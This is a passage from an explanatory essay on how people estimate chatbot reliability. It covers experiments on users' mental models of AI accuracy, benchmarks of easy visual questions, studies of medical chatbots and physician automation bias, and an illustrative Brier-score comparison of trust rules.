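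Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and covered subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs left people's estimates unchanged, so people do not extend the rule to everything. To find more pairs that changed people's estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would, and used more of those in each new stage. They collected 18,972 examples.

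People's conclusions were fairly predictable. On a discrimination scale where guessing scores 0.5, BERT scored 0.81 at telling which of 492 new pairs would change people's minds. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one (46% compared with 32%). It also predicted that people would learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry from a correct answer to a basic question about color, but more from a wrong one.

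Judging a chatbot from a few answers sometimes misled people badly. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of which soccer player was in which position, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

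### How a better model can do worse

When people choose which questions to give a model, its results depend on their choices as well as its ability. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. He sees the weaker model fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic. He sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. If a right answer is worth $1 to him, the results depend on what a wrong one costs:

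| Cost of a wrong answer | Gain from the weaker model | Gain from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $100 | $150 |
| $1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | $100 | −$300 |

The stronger model answers every question the weaker one can and 100 more, but he is worse off using it whenever a mistake costs more than $1. If he had known about the gap, he would have gained $200 from the stronger model at any of these costs.

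Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for almost any two models, provided that people choose questions badly enough. To see whether it might happen in practice, they scored eight real models on how well people's expectations would match the models' results, with 1 as a perfect match. They calculated the score for users who act on an answer only if they are at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure of it. A higher threshold means that mistakes cost more, as in the checking rule. These are the scores for the models that did worst and best at the 50% threshold, with GPT-3.5 in between:

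| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it seems. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order may be partly due to chance. The researchers also used BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, not the beliefs of people who had used the models.

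The score also leaves out how many mistakes a model makes. When mistakes are very harmful, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in the wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people accept 62% of those answers, while another gets 60 wrong and people accept 61%. The first model has the slightly worse score, but its users accept about 12 wrong answers and the other model's users about 37. The results are therefore good evidence that people foresaw GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of much weaker models, but not that people would have been safer with a weaker model.

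### Expecting AI to find the same questions hard

The tutor's reasoning assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people assume this about AI too, a habit they call human projection. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT got roughly one in five wrong at every level of difficulty, from questions nearly everyone could answer to those hardly anyone could.

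The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The estimates for ChatGPT were about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, compared with about 85% and 30% for a person. How hard a question was for humans affected the ChatGPT estimates about half as much as the estimates for a person, but it should not have affected the ChatGPT estimates at all.

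Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real accuracy, but they trusted it too much on questions that were easy for people and too little on hard ones. Like Ben, they tried to sort the answers by varying their confidence, but they based it on how hard each question was for people, which was unrelated to which answers were wrong. Here they would have done better to give every answer the same 80%, as Ana does.

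People also judged ChatGPT from a single answer, as a tutor would judge a student. Seeing it answer a question correctly raised their confidence in its answer to another question by about 11 percentage points more if 80% of people had missed the first question than if 10% had. Seeing it fail lowered their confidence by about 5 points more if the question was the easy one than if it was the hard one.

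ChatGPT 3.5 is now old, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that other models have the same flat pattern. The lasting result is that people relied on human difficulty even where it was useless.

### Whether practice corrects the mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux next had participants practice by delegating 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person. After each choice, participants saw whether the answer was right. Half were grade-school problems, which people got right 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI got 66% of each kind right. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

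Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan," with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box." Of the 59 people in the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both hard and easy problems, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like presentation encourages people to assume that if an AI beats humans at hard problems, it must also beat them at easy ones.

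But more than half of the people with Morgan got it right, so most of them did not judge it entirely as they would a person. The mistake was also hard to notice, because if someone gave 15 of the easy problems to the AI and 15 to people, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by luck. It also made only a small difference to the score. Giving Morgan everything led to an average of about 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. An earlier, larger group also used the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of these participants had misjudged which problems people find hard.

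*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on a wider range of topics, in which 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Without feedback, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. They also expected an AI's performance to vary less between kinds of problem than another person's, as the tenant does when he goes from tax to marble.

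Two-thirds of the participants saw the real scores after each set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, or 48 to 72 questions, and then changed little. Even after all 16 sets, they estimated the scores of the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than those of equally accurate human partners.

People may learn less from ordinary use of chatbots, because they seldom see a score. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about money, such as whether to take a risk or share with someone else. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict the choice they had made themselves. People with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately.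 Because these decisions have no right answers, the study shows how people treat AI like a person but does not test how they judge its accuracy.

### A parenting chatbot that gave odd answers

People also judge others by the kinds of mistakes they make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. Dewey finds the prepared question that best matches what a parent typed and displays an answer the site's staff have approved. Its advice is therefore sound but sometimes on the wrong subject.

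In one example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to install the seat in the front or back of the car is useless, but a person might misread the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless but much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but had rated one misunderstanding more reasonable than the other.

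They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Some parents saw the reasonable mistakes and others the strange ones:

| | Reasonable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Both groups trusted Dewey less after the mistakes, but trust fell about 75% more among those who saw the strange ones. The figures for later use represent only about 15 and 6 people, so they are much less certain than the figures for the choice of link.

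Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange mistakes, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful. Parents who had seen only five answers could not know this, and it may be reasonable to suspect that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food has other faults. However, a strange mistake is less dangerous than a plausible one. An answer about baby food won't lead a parent to buy the wrong car seat, but the tenant might ruin the marble worktop if the chatbot gave him advice for granite without saying so.

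### Hard mathematics and easy pictures

Current models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they offer a more extreme test of whether a model that answers hard questions correctly will also answer easy ones correctly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original Tier 4 problems in each of two attempts, though the two sets of solved problems were not identical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

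Anyone who could do that would surely be able to count coffee mugs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on tasks of this kind. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16:

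| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

GPT-6 Astra was therefore about as accurate at counting mugs and similar tasks as at some of the hardest mathematics problems ever put in a test. We would expect a person with its mathematical ability to get nearly all the easy questions right, unless distracted.

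The 86% average in the last column does not mean that the models give a wrong answer 14% of the time. If each of GPT-6 Astra's answers had an independent 96.8% chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row right only 59% of the time. It did better because it tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

People working with only pen and paper or a plain notepad got 90.8% of the first questions in each group right, less than the best models got on a single try. The researchers did not test whether people could get 16 in a row, and at that rate many probably couldn't. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so current models probably do better on everyday easy questions than on these.

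People and models found different things hard, which is the more important result for someone judging a chatbot. On the full set of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and most accurate on questions about what a picture shows (84%). The 18 models in the main test showed the opposite order on the final questions, scoring 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on pictures. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Assuming that a chatbot struggles with the same questions as people didn't help predict ChatGPT 3.5's performance, and on these questions it would lead to wrong predictions about which categories the models find harder.

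### Why pictures cause so many of the mistakes

About 73% of the models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were errors in seeing. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, often when one object partly hid another. Many answers were close, such as a count off by one. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include pictures, but models were also less consistent on those questions. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right for 92.5% of the question groups on mathematics and procedures, compared with 73.9% of those on pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

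Letting a model reason for longer helps much more with text than with pictures. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its rate of getting all 16 right fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on pictures. A plausible explanation is that reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation but can't make up for failing to see a mug in a picture.

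Suppose the tenant sends the chatbot a photo of the cleaner's label instead of typing out the ingredients. The chatbot now has to read small print on a curved bottle as well as know some chemistry. His earlier tax questions tested neither skill, and reading text in images was among the categories where models did worst and people did well. He would do better to type the ingredients, or at least ask the chatbot to list them so he can check the list against the bottle, which requires no chemistry.

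### What people do after a false answer

Many people judge a chatbot only by the mistakes they happen to notice. In the online survey by Ryser and colleagues from December 2024 and January 2025, 68% of ChatGPT users said they had come across a false but plausible answer. Asked how such answers affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

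Some respondents changed what they did, including one who went back to Google. Another became suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before, and one excused the mistakes because people make them too. A few lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a false answer. One of them said "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure.

Ryser and colleagues interpret these responses as people adjusting their trust to suit the situation. But the survey did not measure how accurate ChatGPT's answers were, so it can't show whether people's trust came to match that accuracy more closely. Someone whose trust did not change may have ignored a warning or expected occasional mistakes all along. Someone who became suspicious of every answer after seeing one example has probably overreacted, unless they had thought ChatGPT was never wrong.

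The mistakes people notice are also a biased sample. Among those who had received false answers, 58% said they recognized them by the poor quality of the content, and one participant only checked answers that seemed wrong or unclear. Some users (14%) were unsure whether they had ever received one. Checking only answers that seem wrong catches obvious mistakes but misses well-written ones on subjects the user doesn't know, which do the most harm. A person can therefore use a chatbot for years, notice few errors, and conclude that it makes few.

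### When spot checks help

A spot check avoids this bias if the user chooses which answers to check before seeing whether they look right. A few checks are still weak evidence. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance. If the tenant initially thought he was equally likely to have either chatbot, five right answers should make him only about 72% sure that he has the better one.

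How many checks he needs depends on his threshold. Suppose a chatbot's accuracy is *a*, and each answer is independent of the others. Its chance of getting *n* answers in a row right is *a*ⁿ. If *n* is large enough to make this less than 5%, an unbroken run is fairly good evidence that the chatbot is more accurate than *a*:

| Accuracy to exceed | Right answers in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% (the coaster) | 5 |
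| 80% | 14 |
| 95% (the worktop) | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the chatbot makes even one mistake along the way, he needs more checks. Five checks are enough for the coaster, but visiting a stonemason 59 times to avoid one visit about a worktop would not be worthwhile. A cleaning firm that asks such questions every day should, under the checking rule, check every answer until it has reason to think the chatbot is right more than 95% of the time. It can therefore collect the evidence without making extra checks, by keeping a record of the results. In the trivia experiment, people's estimates settled after a similar number of scored questions, between 48 and 72.

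The test questions also have to be the same kind as those the user will rely on the chatbot for later. Fifty-nine right answers about tax are little evidence that it will be right about marble, and right answers to typed questions are little evidence that it will be right about photos. Even when questions are very similar, a chatbot can get one wrong after answering the others correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when one of the 12 most consistent models made any mistakes in a group of four questions, it usually got only one question wrong, so someone who had tried the other three would have had no warning. Checks can therefore show how often a chatbot fails on a certain kind of question, but seldom which question it will fail on next.

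The model and its settings have to stay the same too. Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on one try, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, got 93.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of getting all 16 right fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the researchers set it to reason less. A record from the older Claude would have made the newer one look worse than it is, and a record from a setting with more reasoning would make a setting with less look better than it is. After an update, the firm should start a new record or at least go back to checking some answers.

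If the firm keeps a separate record for each kind of question, it can do what Ben does. Suppose the chatbot has been right 98% of the time about typed lists of ingredients but only 85% of the time about photos of labels. For a marble worktop, the firm can then accept answers based on typed lists and check those based on photos.

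## Treating the chatbot like a doctor

Suppose the tenant gets a headache after an hour of cleaning and asks the chatbot whether he should worry. If he treats its reply like a doctor's, he expects it to be right about most common complaints and follows advice he can't judge for himself. Anthropic's constitution gives good doctors as an example of a source people can depend on this way.

### What trust in a doctor rests on

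Doctors train for years, and much of that training is treating patients under supervision. A regulator licenses them and can take the license away, and patients can sue them for careless treatment. A chatbot has had part of this training, because its model has learned from a great deal of medical writing. But it has no license, and it is much less clear who would pay for harm caused by its advice.

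A doctor can also listen to a patient's chest or order a blood test, while a chatbot depends on what the patient types or uploads. But examinations and tests often don't change the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and a conversation with the patient agreed with the final diagnosis.

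Chatbots are built for conversation, but in a medical conversation the doctor leads. A doctor might ask the tenant whether the headache came on suddenly, and whether he had used anything else in the room, because some cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. If he doesn't know about the gas, he has no reason to mention the bleach. How closely a chatbot resembles a doctor therefore depends a great deal on the questions it asks.

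### How many people ask chatbots about health

ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports two polls from that year. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 29% of Americans use AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults had used chatbots, and 20% of those users, or about 10% of all adults, had done so for medical advice. The polls may differ because "health information" covers much more than "medical advice."

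In the KFF poll, 56% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true health information from false on chatbots. The experiment by Warren and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A CNN poll found that 69% of Americans trust AI companies only a little, or not at all, to do what is best for users. This is compatible with the KFF result, because a person can doubt a company's motives and still think its chatbot has a lot of medical knowledge.

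### Trust in the text and trust in the label

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of who wrote health information from the effect of who people think wrote it. They took 75 health questions with answers from professionals and had GPT-4 write its own answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people read either the professionals' answers or GPT-4's. The label on each answer named either a human professional or AI as the author, and participants didn't know that some labels were false.

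People trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals', but they also trusted answers labeled as human more than answers labeled as AI, regardless of who wrote them. The topic of the answer (symptoms, treatment or health in general) made no significant difference. Osborne and Bailey had found much the same with dating advice.

Sun and colleagues then recorded the eye movements, pupil size, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature of 40 people as they read such answers in a laboratory. Eye movements differed with both the real author and the label, and skin temperature and the variation in time between heartbeats differed with the label. A program using these recordings was right 73% of the time about whether someone's stated trust was high or low, and 65% of the time about whether a human or GPT-4 had written the text. The label therefore seems to affect how people read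 as well as the ratings they give. But the recordings are only indirect signs of trust, since someone may look longer at a sentence because it is interesting, doubtful or hard to understand.

The experiments don't show whether people trusted the right answers. Two researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the professionals' and kept only those both researchers approved, so participants had no bad AI advice to reject. Nearly two-thirds of the people in the survey were between 18 and 24, and probably had less experience of illness than most patients.

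### An AI system that outperformed generalist doctors

In October 2026, the journal Science published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. The agents propose diagnoses, criticize them, and decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order. Microsoft tested the system and a group of generalist physicians on simulated patients, and gave these results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026):

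| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. Without these materials, they got only 22% right, according to a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). In an earlier version of the study, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%, but *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) points out that those physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. Allowing reference materials partly answers that objection. The materials helped, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system.

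The 36% is still not a fair estimate of how often doctors are right, because the cases are among the hardest the journal has published and no specialists took part. In a real hospital, a generalist would normally pass such a patient to a specialist or a team.

The 83% is no better an estimate of how often a chatbot would be right about the tenant's headache. MAI-DxO gets results for the tests it orders in the simulation, but the tenant can't order a brain scan. The simulated patients also came from cases that doctors had already investigated and written up. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not show whether patients would do better, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

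How MAI-DxO differs from an ordinary chatbot may matter less than how much information each is given. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), attributes much of the system's improvement to the general models inside it, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Another study in Science, from April 2026, found that an OpenAI model on its own matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with heart inflammation whose lupus, a disease of the immune system, the model correctly suspected. The clue was in the patient's medical records, and most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't supply theirs.

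### When members of the public describe the symptoms

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which Bean and colleagues tested what happens when the information has to come through an ordinary person. The researchers first gave scenarios about ten medical conditions directly to three models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. They then asked almost 1,300 volunteers to work out what was wrong in a scenario and what to do about it, using either one of the models or another method, usually a search engine.

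| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | 44% |

People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, so chatbot users did slightly worse than they would have with a web search.

Volunteers often gave the chatbot information bit by bit, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever," and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache," and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal.

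For someone deciding whether to go to a hospital, the second column matters more than the fall from 95% to 35%, which has attracted the most attention. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right action only slightly more than half the time, and involving people lowered this by about 12 percentage points. So poor descriptions can't explain most of the wrong decisions about what to do.

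The volunteers were also acting out a written scenario. People who are actually ill can notice new symptoms and answer questions a scenario doesn't cover, but they may be frightened or too unwell to type much.

### Chatbots that ask first

The models in that study date from 2024. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with people's own symptoms, suggests that part of the problem is who leads the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, two asked the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and two chose their own questions.

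In the study, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The researchers counted the chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among the five possibilities it listed. The versions that asked standard questions were right 78% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, the four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

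The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations and made their own lists. This is good evidence that it could interpret what patients told it. But the clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a visit to a doctor.

Breda and colleagues' measure is also easier to satisfy than the one used for Bean's volunteers. A list of five possibilities can contain the right one even if the patient doesn't pick it, and the study didn't measure what people did next. The results suggest that a good interview can get the information to the chatbot, but it may not get the patient to act on the answer.

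Newer chatbots still don't always ask questions before giving medical advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four made-up complaints that sounded harmless or vague at first, such as vomiting that might be food poisoning. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model recommended home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask first about things like age, severity, timing and danger signs, none of the 12 first replies recommended home treatment.

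The instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be an emergency. Without the instruction, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illnesses or regular medicines, and only one did with it. In a separate example, ChatGPT recommended rest and bland food first and asked about major medical conditions only at the end of a long reply, which a sick person might not finish reading.

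The exception was chest pain, which all three models answered with warnings and questions even without the instruction. The danger may therefore be greatest when a serious problem sounds minor. But Hua and colleagues chose only four cases to illustrate the problem and ran each once per model and condition, so 9 in 12 is not an estimate of how often it occurs in general.

### How the format changes the advice

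In another widely reported study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six other leading models and pointed out that the 51.6% comes from only four emergency cases, each in 16 versions.

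The new test used one version of each of those cases. The models underrated the urgency in 17% of their responses when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original study, and in 50% when they replied in their own words to messages that read more like a patient's. But in all of those supposed failures, the model advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which counted as wrong because the patient should have gone to an emergency department at once. In 60% of the replies, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report.

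The letters could also be misleading. In a separate test with an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

Across all 60 cases, most of which were not clear emergencies, the six models chose an acceptable level of urgency between 79% and 84% of the time, depending on the format. That is higher than the 56% that Bean and colleagues found for models alone, but the two tests used different cases, so the figures don't show how much models have improved. No patients took part in the new test either.

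According to Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually becoming less urgent, when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. A doctor may also hear that a patient's wife thinks it is nothing, but can look at the patient and decide how much weight to give her opinion.

### Doctors who see wrong AI advice

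Doctors may miss a chatbot's mistakes because they, too, can rely too much on AI (the automation bias that Skitka studied in simulated cockpits). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the patients contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

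Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both averages include the three patients for whom neither group received flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the first group.

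The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because it had no group without AI. Physicians given flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the benefit of good advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions on their own, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI than without it.

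When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the mistakes that seemed well supported may also have been harder to spot. Still, even specialists who read the sources could accept a wrong answer because of them.

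An experiment with 27 radiologists found larger drops in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes how the radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The radiologists had good reason to think the system was more accurate than it was. The researchers had made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A system with that later accuracy of 70% would get its first ten suggestions all right only about 3% of the time.

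In a further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 physicians, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong for three of six patients. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

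The traffic light could help physicians decide which advice to doubt, which an average accuracy figure can't do, but the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. The remedy may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

A doctor's opinion is therefore not always independent of a chatbot's. If the tenant's doctor consults the same chatbot, the two may agree because the doctor has followed the chatbot's answer. The tenant would learn more by describing his symptoms to the doctor before mentioning what the chatbot said.

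### When the comparison leads to too much or too little trust

The doctor comparison is most dangerous when a chatbot tells someone to stay at home after reading one short message. The tenant would not expect a doctor to reassure him before asking any questions, so he shouldn't give a chatbot's reassurance the same weight as a doctor's if the chatbot asked none. In Breda and colleagues' study, answers that followed an interview were more accurate, so he can reasonably trust such answers more than answers to a single vague sentence.

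Under the checking rule, the tenant should also treat advice to stay at home differently from advice to get help. Suppose a visit to a doctor costs him $100, and he values the harm from a missed emergency at $1 million. He should stay at home only if he is more than 99.99% sure that it is safe. He may be that sure about a mild headache of a kind he has often had, without asking anyone. But no chatbot has a good enough record to make him that sure about a sudden, very severe headache. If the chatbot tells him to go to a hospital, he should usually go even if he suspects it is being too cautious, because a wasted trip costs far less than a missed emergency.

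A chatbot's advice can also seem safe because it is right about most patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three models, including GPT-5.5, answered many questions about breathing problems well. But all three underrated the urgency of some cases, particularly acute and high-risk ones, where a mistake does the most harm.

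Comparing a chatbot to a doctor leads people to trust it too little when they dismiss its answer only because it has no license and can't examine them. Some of Bean's volunteers ignored correct diagnoses. If the tenant already has test results and a doctor's notes, the chatbot has much of the information an examination would provide, and his situation is closer to the studies in which models matched or outperformed doctors. He could take an unexpected suggestion, such as lupus, back to his doctor, who can test for it. Even an improbable suggestion is worth raising, since asking about it during a visit takes little effort.

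He can also improve the answer by describing the problem the way a doctor would want to hear it. "Headache, probably the heat" leaves out most of what matters and suggests a harmless cause. He would do better to write when the headache began, how bad it is, what other symptoms and illnesses he has, which medicines he takes and which products he was using. He could also ask the chatbot to question him before it gives advice.

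## Which comparisons match measured accuracy across subjects

Each of the seven comparisons is a way for the tenant to estimate *p*, the chance that an answer is right. If he compares the chatbot to a calculator, a textbook, a doctor or an unknown blogger, he uses the same estimate for every answer. With the other three comparisons, his estimate depends on the links in an answer, how sure it sounds, or how the chatbot did on earlier questions. To judge which comparison works best, we need a way to score the estimates and a measure of how often chatbots are right in each subject.

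### How to score a rule

The usual method is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better. *ConfidenceBench* scored AI models this way.

If a chatbot is right with probability *a* in some subject, and a person gives every answer there the same confidence *q*, the average score is

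*a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The first part on the right is the penalty for using the wrong figure. The second part remains even when the figure is correct, and the person can reduce it only by telling right answers from wrong ones within the subject.

Suppose half of the tenant's questions are about general chemistry, where the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and half are about branded products, where it is right 65% of the time. If he likens it to a textbook and is 99% confident in every answer, he scores 0.0016 + 0.0475 = 0.0491 on chemistry and 0.1156 + 0.2275 = 0.3431 on branded products, an average of 0.196. The table gives the scores for this and four other rules. It also shows his average cost per answer under each, assuming he follows the checking rule, a check costs $5, and a mistake would ruin a $20 marble tray or a $50 marble lamp. All the numbers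 are illustrative.

| His confidence | Brier score | Cost with the tray | Cost with the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right figure for each subject | 0.1375 | $3.00 | $3.75 |
| 80% throughout | 0.160 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| "Textbook," 99% throughout | 0.196 | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| The two right figures swapped | 0.2275 | $6.00 | $11.25 |
| "Unknown blogger," 50% throughout | 0.250 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

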